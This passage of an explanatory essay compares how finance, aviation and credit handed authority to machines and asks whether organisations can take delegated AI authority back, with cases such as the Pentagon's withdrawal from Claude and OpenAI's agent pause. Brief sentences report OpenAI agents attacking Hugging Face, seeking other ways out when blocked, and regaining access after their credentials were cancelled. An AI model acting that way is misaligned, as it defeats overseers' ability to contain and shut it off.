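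Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a company with an agent on almost every consumer device might cause catastrophic data loss before its poor safety record put it out of business. They propose spreading power among many companies to limit how far any one mistake can reach. But this also increases the number of firms that could make a mistake, which worsens the curse. Decentralisation is therefore safer where each firm's mistakes stay small, as with a damaged customer database, and riskier where a single release could spread on its own, as Austin's rabbits did.

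National rules have the same limitation. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when each country follows its own law, the country keenest on an initiative is the most likely to allow it. China's restrictions protect its ministries' computers from attacks launched in any country, but they don't stop someone abroad from running an agent that can publish anything.

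## How did finance, aviation and credit hand authority to machines?

Stock exchanges, airlines and lenders had to decide how much authority to give machines long before anyone gave a language model access to email. They mostly handed it over one function at a time, and many of the limits they use today were introduced after specific disasters.

### Program trading and the 1987 crash

In the 1980s, the New York Stock Exchange relied on specialists, dealers who each had to keep trading orderly in their assigned stocks. Its designated order turnaround (DOT) system sent them brokers' orders electronically. If a specialist didn't report a trade within three minutes, the exchange confirmed it anyway at a reference price, and the specialist had to take the other side if nobody else had, as Carlson (2007) explains in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*. Specialists kept their role, but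 the system could commit a slow one to a trade he hadn't agreed to.

DOT made *program trading* practical, in which computers trade many stocks at once when certain conditions are met. One kind, *index arbitrage*, profited from gaps between the price of the stocks in an index and the price of futures, which are contracts on the index's later value. The other kind, *portfolio insurance*, used a model to calculate how much of a fund to hold in shares, with the amount shrinking as prices fell. The insurers ran the model from time to time and traded in batches, so people were still involved, but they had agreed in advance to sell when prices fell.

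This protects one investor well enough, but it can hurt everyone if many do it. Suppose insured funds sell $1 billion of shares for every 1% that the market falls, and every $2 billion of sales pushes the market down another 1%. A 4% fall then causes a further 2%, which causes another 1%, and so on until the market is down 8%. If $1 billion of sales were enough to push the market down 1%, the selling would never stop.

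A week before the crash of 19 October 1987, the Wall Street Journal reported critics' fears that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks". On the day of the crash, the main American share indexes fell between 18% and 23%. Portfolio insurers made roughly 40% of that day's index futures sales, excluding sales by market makers, who trade to keep the market supplied.

Investigators disagreed about how much of the crash portfolio insurance explained. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American stock markets, listed several ways it could have done damage. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures traded, agreed after an inquiry that it had contributed significantly but thought it couldn't account for the size of the crash. The acting head of the futures regulator said the trading records didn't fit the theory of a downward spiral at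 all. Many sellers had no portfolio insurance. The economist Robert Shiller found in a survey that investors had reacted more to falling prices than to any news, and people don't need a computer to follow a rule of selling when others sell.

The next morning, the exchange stopped index arbitrage traders from using DOT. This was the obvious way to restrain the machines, but it removed many of the traders who normally bought futures when portfolio insurers pushed the price down. As a result, the link between the futures and stock markets partly broke down.

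In 1988 the SEC approved a longer-lasting restriction, Rule 80A, which limited certain orders once the Dow Jones index had moved 50 points in a day. Fifty points was about 2.5% of the index at the time but only about 0.6% ten years later, so the limit tightened without anyone deciding to tighten it. It took effect nine times in 1993 and 366 times in 1998, according to the SEC's notice *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2007). The New York Stock Exchange changed the trigger to 2% in 1999 and dropped the rule in 2007, saying that it neither restrained nor increased volatility. A related device, the "sidecar", held program trades in a separate file for five minutes when futures fell 12 points. The exchange had already proposed abolishing it, according to an SEC order.

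Market-wide circuit breakers, which date from 1988, have lasted much longer. They stop both people and programs from trading. Under the current version, from 2012, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index halts trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall halts it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The first two halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, once just one second after the market opened. The SEC (2021) reports that a working group of exchanges and industry advisers concluded that the halts had worked as intended.

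### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when worries about European debt had already pushed prices down, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used an algorithm that targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, the company had combined manual trading with several algorithms and took more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts (MarketWatch, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash*, 2010, reprinting an edited summary of the official report).

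Trading volume was a bad guide to how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second, began passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. If traders exchanged 100,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm would sell 9,000 in the next. If they then swapped the same contracts twice as often, it would sell 18,000, even though no new buyer had appeared.

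Major indexes that were already down over 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, according to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. The Chicago exchange's automatic pause for such cascades then stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover.

A second crisis hit individual shares, and firms' own safeguards made it worse. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading after a sudden price move so that staff could check the cause. Each pause was prudent, but so many firms paused at once that some sellers found almost no buyers. Their orders were filled at placeholder prices, which dealers post only because they are required to quote a price. Some shares sold for a penny, while some buyers paid $100,000 a share.

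The exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their levels minutes earlier, so a retail investor who had sold at half price got nothing back. Many firms complained that not knowing in advance which trades would stand had affected their willingness to trade.

None of the market-wide circuit breakers had been triggered, so regulators added narrower ones. From June 2010, a stock that moved 10% in five minutes stopped trading for five minutes. In 2012 the SEC approved a plan to limit extreme swings in individual stocks, and made it permanent in 2019.

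### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity without checking them first, which traders called "naked access". The SEC had already proposed to ban it in January 2010, more than three months before the flash crash. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the final rule from that November, illustrates the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. In two minutes, it would send $720 million of orders.

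The rule makes brokers check orders before they reach the market and block any that look erroneous or would exceed a preset financial limit. With few exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself and can't rely on a customer's promise to do so. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule.

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, over a year after the rule's first compliance date, it lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in a software update. According to the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician copied new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused an old switch that activated that code. The old code had counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped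 when an order was complete, but Knight moved the counting elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the code.

Knight's eighth server received 212 customer orders and filled them over and over, making four million trades in 45 minutes. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made them fail in the same way. For 37 stocks, the price moved more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

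Knight had safeguards, but it hadn't connected them to anything that could stop an order. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion. Its main monitoring tool relied on someone watching the screen and knowing the limits by heart. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

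Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send bad orders. In 2013, it paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. By then, Knight had merged with another trading firm.

### Algorithms and AI agents in today's markets

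Estimates of automated trading depend on what they include. Markets Media's *How U.S. Liquidity Is Being Redefined* puts high-frequency firms and non-bank market makers at close to 45% of US share trading in 2025. WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* puts high-frequency trading alone at just over half in the US and between 24% and 43% in Europe, but doesn't date the figures.

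Algorithms and software that picks where to send an order handled 43% of trading by investors such as pension funds in the 2025 financial year, according to Markets Media's *US Equities Trading Revenues Jumped in 2025*. Pension fund managers usually decide what to sell and leave the timing to an algorithm, while a high-frequency firm's programs also choose what to trade.

The market access rule doesn't distinguish between these programs and an AI agent. The broker is responsible for all trading under its identity, so if it connected an agent to an exchange, the agent's orders would have to pass the same checks. Retail firms such as Charles Schwab are stricter with outside agents.

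### Aviation

The American inventor Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an autopilot near Paris in 1914 by flying past a crowd with his hands in the air. Autopilots like his kept an aircraft steady, and the pilot could take over at any time. Automatic landing gave machines much more authority, because in thick fog a pilot may see the runway too late to correct a mistake. A British Trident made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers in 1965.

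British regulators allowed automatic landing systems no more than about one fatal accident in ten million landings. Nobody could test that directly, since it would take about 30 million landings without a fatal accident to be 95% confident. Engineers instead gave the Trident three control channels, so that two could outvote a faulty one. If each channel fails once in 10,000 landings, and the failures are unrelated, at least two will fail together about three times in 100 million landings, which meets the standard. Careful engineers can keep the failures of three sets of gyroscopes and wiring nearly independent, but not those of three copies of one language model, which share the same flaws.

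The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, gave computers authority over the pilot. In normal flight, its *envelope protection* prevents the pilot from banking too steeply or pulling up so hard that the aircraft stalls. On Boeing's 777, the controls get heavier near the limits, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can exceed those limits.

Both approaches have a good record, but the protections depend on accurate data. In 2008, a Qantas A330 with similar protections twice pitched down by itself because one unit was sending false readings, injuring more than 100 people. Airbus then changed the software. In 2009, the loss of protection helped cause the crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot and stall protection dropped out, and a crew with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died.

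Authority also moved from air traffic controllers to a machine. After a collision over California in 1986, the US Congress required airliners to carry a system now called TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft and tells the crew to climb or descend. On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were approaching each other over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS told the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The controller, who was working alone and couldn't see those instructions, told the Russian crew to descend. They followed his instruction while the cargo crew followed TCAS, and the planes collided, killing 71 people.

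Before the accident, international rules were unclear about whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted, and two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in 2001 after one crew followed the controller. The rules now tell pilots to follow TCAS even if the controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This is because the units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends, which works only if both crews obey. It has little to do with whether TCAS makes better decisions than a controller. Pilots still fly the manoeuvre, although the autopilot can now do it on some Airbus aircraft.

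Boeing gave a machine authority that pilots didn't know about. The 737 MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. An early design could move that part 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, let MCAS act repeatedly, and had it rely on one sensor at a time, though the aircraft carried two. Pilots' manuals didn't explain MCAS.

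In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight. The crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure. The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide. The American regulator, the FAA, let it fly again in November 2020 with a much weaker MCAS, which compares both sensors, acts once per event, and can't push the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up. The FAA also required simulator training for pilots, which Boeing had tried to avoid.

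More recently, Garmin has sold Autoland, a system that can fly a small aircraft on its own, but only in an emergency. If the pilot collapses, a passenger presses a button and Autoland picks an airport, announces itself over the radio, lands and stops the engine. The FAA first approved it in 2020. In December 2025 it landed a turboprop in Colorado after the cabin lost pressure. According to the operator, the pilots were conscious but chose to leave it in control.

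Manufacturers have also wanted airliners to cross oceans with one pilot at the controls while the other sleeps. Research commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show that, with today's cockpits, this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The problems it raised included a pilot falling ill while alone and a woken colleague needing time to become alert. Autopilots have flown most of the cruise for decades, but a second pilot stays at the controls to check the first.

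### Credit

Until the 1950s, a loan officer usually decided whether an applicant seemed trustworthy. In 1956, the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded a company that sold lenders *scorecards*, which gave points for facts such as how long someone had held a job. The lender set a minimum score. The officer could sometimes overrule the result, but much of the officer's authority had moved to whoever chose the facts, the points and the minimum.

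Lenders of the period often treated women worse than men, for example by ignoring a wife's income. The US Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to ban discrimination by sex and marital status, and extended it in 1976 to race, religion, age and other characteristics. The law applies to loan officers as well as scorecards. The 1976 version also entitles rejected applicants to a statement of the reasons, and under the regulations lenders must do more than tell them their score was too low. In Germany, the woman who challenged SCHUFA had to go to court to seek an explanation of her score.

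A scorecard makes it easy for a lender to meet its duty to explain a refusal. Suppose a lender requires 200 points and an applicant gets 180, having lost 45 for a short time in her job and 30 for missed payments. The lender can give her those two reasons, and she knows what to change. A model that combines hundreds of facts doesn't produce such a list. The lender has to estimate which facts mattered most, and two reasonable methods may give different answers. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that a lender couldn't excuse itself by saying its model was too complicated to explain.

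In 1995, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders, introduced software that judged applications within minutes. At first, the software could approve a loan, but a person could still review an application it didn't approve. This was a sensible way to delegate because the software dealt with the easy cases and people spent their time on the doubtful ones.

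The software didn't prevent the mortgage crisis of 2007–2009. Lenders had made many loans without checking borrowers' incomes, and a model can't correct an income that someone has made up. The software's share of the blame is hard to separate from that of the people who set its standards and profited from looser ones. The US government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. Since 2014, lenders have had to make a reasonable effort to establish that a borrower can repay. The rule didn't return lending decisions to loan officers, and for several years a loan could qualify for legal protection because the two companies' software had classified it as eligible for them to buy.

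Newer lenders use machine learning, which finds patterns in data that nobody specified in advance. Upstart, for example, considers facts such as education as well as credit history. In 2019 the consumer bureau reported results from the company's own tests, in which its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, at average interest rates 16% lower. Critics said that using education could penalise graduates of colleges with mostly Black students. Such models also learn from past data, and after pandemic support for borrowers ended, many personal loans from 2021 defaulted more often than lenders had predicted.

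### Did any field take authority back?

Boeing's MCAS is the clearest case of people taking authority back from a machine. The software still performs the same function but has lost most of its power over the pilot. The New York Stock Exchange also took authority away from program traders, first by barring arbitrage from DOT and then through Rule 80A, but it restored that authority 19 years later. Many funds gave up portfolio insurance after the 1987 crash without a regulator requiring it.

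Each of these reversals affected a single function, and machines' overall share of trading, flying and lending kept growing. In the cockpit, the rule adopted after the Überlingen accident gave a machine more authority. Most new rules limited what a machine could do in rare conditions and left its everyday work alone. That may be why the circuit breakers outlasted Rule 80A. Circuit breakers halt the whole market but are rarely triggered, whereas Rule 80A took effect 366 times in one year and cost arbitrage traders money each time.

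Some limits also had causes other than losses. The ban on naked access came before the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent, and campaigners won a requirement that lenders give reasons for refusing credit because the refusals were unfair. European regulators have so far kept two pilots in the cockpit because nobody has shown that one is safe enough. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of restraint, but here it comes from a regulator that can refuse permission in advance.

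### Is this fair evidence about general-purpose agents?

Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that handing authority to AI resembles these earlier cases. Finance, aviation and credit had stronger reasons to delegate than most offices will ever have, since no person can trade in microseconds or see through fog. Machines took over the fast parts, and people kept setting the goals and changing the rules. The limits that worked best were outside the machine. A trading halt stops a program however clever it is, and doesn't depend on the program having good values. Many AI agents will also do narrow jobs. If the AI copy that handles banking at the small company can pay only approved suppliers up to a fixed amount, it is closer to a credit scorecard than to a superintelligence.

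The counterargument is that people could list in advance what these machines were for. Engineers could test Autoland because landing is one task, and lenders could check credit scores against whether borrowers repaid. Nobody can write such a list for an agent with a browser and a command line. Knight's old code did enormous damage by repeating one action, and a limit that blocked its orders would have stopped it, whereas the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face looked for another way out when one was closed.

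These industries also had gatekeepers. An aircraft needs a certificate and a trading order has to go through a licensed broker, but anyone can download OpenClaw. The changes were slower too. Half a century passed between Sperry's demonstration and the Trident's landing, which gave regulators time to learn from accidents that were mostly small enough to survive, whereas AI companies now release new models every few months.

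Even the narrow systems surprised the people who ran them, usually because several parts interacted in a way nobody had tested. Portfolio insurance was harmless when few funds used it, and each firm's automatic pause in 2010 made sense on its own. General agents will interact with far more things, so the risk of such surprises is greater with them.

The record is therefore good evidence that institutions can contain capable machines where somebody controls access and failures are easy to see, but weak evidence that they will do so elsewhere.

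## Can delegated authority be taken back?

Boeing had time to weaken MCAS because regulators had grounded the 737 MAX and airlines could fly other aircraft. A company that relies on an AI system may have nothing to replace it with. Delegation is reassuring only if people can reverse it, which requires a workable substitute as well as the right to cancel.

Suppose the small company's finance director decides one Friday to stop the AI copy that handles banking from paying invoices. She needs the legal right to stop it, which depends on her job and the contract with the vendor. She needs to be able to stop it technically, which here means cancelling a password. She also needs someone who can pay the suppliers on Monday without it.

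The delegation argument depends on her having the legal right to take the authority back, the technical ability to do so, and another way to pay the suppliers. Without the legal right, she would be breaking a contract or overstepping her job. Without the technical ability, her order would have no effect. Without another way to pay the suppliers, she probably wouldn't give the order.

The company can lose its other way of paying invoices without noticing, because nothing in its records changes. Suppose the two clerks who used to pay the invoices still work there in the banking copy's first month, and stopping the copy would cost €2,000 in overtime. Two years later both have left, and stopping it would mean four months of hiring, training and late payments at €15,000 a month, or €60,000 in total. A fault that costs the company €20,000 would have persuaded the director to stop the copy in the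 first month, but after two years she will put up with it. She has the same formal authority as before, but she will tolerate 30 times as much damage before she uses it.

In an example from Chin and colleagues, a farmer who can't cook stays hungry despite a great harvest. A firm that can switch off its software but can't pay its suppliers without it has a similar problem.

### Who can switch it off

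A model that runs on its vendor's computers is easy to stop, since the customer can cancel her account and the vendor can close it. But some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run it on their own machines. Each user can delete her own copy, but nobody, including the developer, can recall every copy. Cancelling an agent's access can also fail if the agent has found another way in. In July, OpenAI's agents got back online on the same day that it cancelled their credentials.

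### Skills that people stop using

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which often means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But people lose skills they don't use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may perform like a novice when she has to take over. She also has to do it at a difficult moment, because the machine has just run into something it can't handle. The crew of Air France Flight 447 was in this position when ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected.

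Bainbridge thought the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues tried to measure such a loss of skill among Polish endoscopists in a study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. Four centres had started using AI that highlights suspicious growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly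 1.6 to 10.5).

The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period, and busier doctors may find less. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the unaided rate before AI was introduced. AI usually raises detection, which suggests that workload or the mix of patients explains part of the fall. The study covers only 19 doctors, and it didn't measure how quickly they would recover if they stopped using AI altogether. But if using AI caused even half of the fall, a hospital that lost its AI would for a time find adenomas in fewer patients than if it had never bought it.

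Offices are more likely to lose a skill because people leave than because they forget it. The director's two clerks could probably have paid invoices by hand after two years of watching the software, but neither still works there.

### Work built around one supplier

In *Up the Stack*, a July 2026 essay, Narayanan and Akash Kapur argue that changing AI models is easy today because the leading models behave much alike and customers can use tools that send requests to any provider. But AI companies earn thin profits on interchangeable models, so Narayanan and Kapur expect these companies to sell products that are harder to leave.

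An AI product collects a customer's documents, conversation history and working procedures, which a rival's model would lack even if it were just as good. Multi-year contracts and prepaid credits can also make switching harder. Users get attached to particular models too, and when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, their protests led it to bring the model back.

Narayanan and Kapur worry most about "digital workers", agents that work with every team in a company. They think Anthropic's Claude Tag, released in June 2026, may be the first from a major developer. An agent like this would soon hold much of what a company knows but has never written down. Unless the company can move that knowledge elsewhere, the agent becomes an employee that "effectively cannot be fired".

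This is a forecast about business strategy, and Narayanan and Kapur note that some attempts at lock-in have failed, such as OpenAI's store for customised chatbots. They also expect companies to resist digital workers more than any other product. Still, one of the two main proponents of the view that people can keep power from AI expects delegated power to get harder to take back.

### Rivals who carry on

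Competition can make an old way of working unaffordable. Suppose that handling an order by hand costs the small company €10, and it charges €10.50. AI then cuts the cost to €8 for every firm in the market, and competition pushes the price down to €8.50. If the director goes back to handling orders by hand, she loses €1.50 on each one, or €300 a day on 200 orders, even though her staff work exactly as they did when the company was profitable. The longer the whole market has used AI, the less the director can assume that she could go back to working without it just because the company once did.

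### How the Pentagon left Anthropic

The largest withdrawal so far began on 27 February 2026, when the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic had refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the military used Claude in that war despite the order.

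Even the legal right to take authority back has taken months to litigate. The government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which let it forbid contractors to use the company's products. A California court struck down one designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The appeals court split two to one and relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates to it (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed that request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

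Replacing Claude was harder than ordering its removal. Claude was the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks, and Maven, the intelligence and targeting platform that Palantir runs, included workflows people had built with Claude Code. In March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take over a month just to begin the phase-out, according to Mint's *Anthropic shut out of US defence deals?*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* that Claude was "not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop".

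Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) gives the best account of the difficulty of replacing Claude at that stage. A contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel, and some delayed switching because they expected the two sides to settle.

On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC it had stopped using Anthropic's products, but people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was embedded in Maven and had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after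 blacklisting company, BBC told*). The accounts of Maven are hard to reconcile unless Claude remained in some part of the platform that Michael left out.

If the Pentagon's statement is right, the withdrawal took 220 days, more than five weeks longer than Hegseth allowed. The actual time may be longer. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities" or the tasks Anthropic refuses, which doesn't rule out other uses (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

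The Pentagon made the change in seven months, during a war, though the contractor had predicted 12 to 18. It had the money to pay several rivals at once. Michael says that Maven's users like newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and find xAI's Grok faster than both. He has a strong incentive to say so, and in March an IT contractor complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Nobody has published what the change cost.

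### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government applied export controls to it and to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, and told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

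Fable 5 was withdrawn quickly, and its users had no say. An executive quoted in Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* says the withdrawal took less than ninety minutes. He also says that hundreds of millions of people already used the technology, which can hardly be true of a model three days old. Few customers had had time to build anything around Fable 5, and Anthropic's older models still worked, so the case gives little idea of how disruptive it would be to lose a model that companies had relied on for a year.

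The suspension probably didn't remove the ability that worried officials, either. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic reports that every other model it tested could write the same code, including models from OpenAI and the Chinese-made Kimi K2.7. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, but it named the models, which makes its claim easier for others to check. When Fable 5 returned, it had a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

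### OpenAI's pause, and Cursor

In September 2026, after the latest in its series of security incidents, OpenAI took authority away from its own agents. It said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, Press Trust of India reported. An earlier pause, in August, covered only some training and lasted two weeks.

OpenAI set no end date for the September pause. It said that it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Because OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition, outsiders can't easily tell whether the pause has ended. The company was probably doing some testing by October, when it told Australian lawmakers about its real-time monitoring, though perhaps not with the models it had paused. The pause is good evidence that a developer can stop its strongest agents for a while, but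 it doesn't show that a company could do without agents, since OpenAI left its less capable models running.

Suppliers can also cut off customers. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to end the coding tool Cursor's access to its models because SpaceX had bought Cursor, and it proposed 12 November as the cutoff date. That gave Cursor 76 days' notice, while Fable 5's users got minutes or hours. Cursor was also better prepared than most customers would be, because it already offered models from several companies.

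### Two companies that brought people back in

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing as much work as 700 full-time staff. Fifteen months later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring again so that customers could always reach a person, though the assistant still handled most chats. Klarna hoped to recruit students and people in rural areas to work from home, which was possible because many people can learn the job quickly, but a hospital that needed endoscopists couldn't recruit them this way.

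Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018, using its own software to forecast their resale prices. It stopped agreeing to new purchases in October 2021 and announced in November that it would close its house-buying business. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million for the third quarter alone and planned to cut about a quarter of its staff. Zillow could stop the software's offers in a day, but it already owned thousands of houses and was still selling them well into 2022.

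Zillow could afford to stop buying houses because most of its profit came from its website, which didn't depend on the house-buying software. Its largest rival, Opendoor, kept buying houses with the help of algorithms and lost $928 million in the third quarter of 2022, so a company doesn't always gain by continuing when a rival stops. But little changed for sellers, because Zillow soon agreed to send Opendoor the people who wanted a quick cash offer.

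### Did people take authority back, or give it to another AI?

Most of these withdrawals moved work from one AI system to another. The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from OpenAI, xAI and others, and people who lost access to Fable 5 in June could use an older Claude model. These cases are good evidence that customers can leave a particular model or supplier, which limits the power of any one system, but they provide little evidence that organisations can manage without AI.

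Whether replacement is enough depends on what has gone wrong. If the banking copy pays false invoices and another company's model doesn't, the director solves her problem by switching. If nobody at the company understands its payments any more, a new vendor won't help, because software will still make the decisions.

At the Pentagon, the closest thing to a return to manual work came in March, when staff went back to Excel, and an official called the change wasteful. Klarna gave some of its work back to people, and Zillow gave up one line of business. None of these organisations had to replace AI in most of its work. None of these cases comes close to the permanent disempowerment that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, but all of them happened while most of the people who did the work before AI were still of working age.

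### One customer or everyone

A company that leaves one AI vendor can usually find another with room. Suppose three vendors each serve 100 companies and each has enough spare computing power for 20 more. One company can switch without causing trouble. If one vendor shuts down, its 100 customers compete for 40 places, and 60 get nothing. If all three shut down, 300 companies look for staff at once, and the people who know the work may have left the trade years before.

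On 19 July 2024, many companies suddenly lost the use of ordinary software when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers one by one. Some airlines wrote boarding passes by hand. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while other large American airlines recovered sooner. The length of the recovery depended on how well each company could work without its computers.

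If only one firm stops using AI, it can find a substitute but may lose its customers to rivals. If every firm in the small company's market went back to handling orders by hand, none could undercut the others. The price could rise to €10.50 again and they could all survive, though customers would pay more and the firms might not find enough people to do the work. A government that ordered an industry to stop using AI would therefore protect firms from being undercut but create a shortage of workers, unless it gave them time to hire and train people.

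### Keeping a way back

The director can preserve the skill by having someone use it. Suppose the company pays 1,000 invoices a month and a clerk handles 50 of them by hand, at five minutes each. At €30 an hour this costs about €125 a month, or €1,500 a year. If this practice would cut the cost of stopping the banking copy from €60,000 to €10,000, it is worth doing if she expects to need to stop the copy more than about once every 33 years. Bainbridge suggested something similar for factories: operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable.

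A fallback procedure has to work without the system it replaces. If the list of suppliers' bank details exists only in the banking copy's memory, nobody can pay the suppliers once the copy is off. Narayanan and Kapur want rules, adopted early, that let customers take their data and working procedures to another vendor, since lock-in gets harder to undo as it grows. Until such rules exist, the company can keep its instructions and records in its own ordinary files.

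Having several suppliers protects against the loss of one, and Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. Using several suppliers costs more because staff have to test every change on each model. It also doesn't preserve manual skills, and it fails if the suppliers all depend on the same cloud company or if one government order covers them all.

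Stopping a system doesn't undo what it has already done, as Zillow found with its houses. Because the bank holds large payments for one day, the director can cancel any mistaken ones from the last day when she cancels the password. She can test the rest by switching the banking copy off for one ordinary working day a year and counting how many invoices her staff pay correctly. One day is a weak test for an absence of four months, but it would reveal a missing password or a forgotten procedure while the copy can still take over again the next morning.
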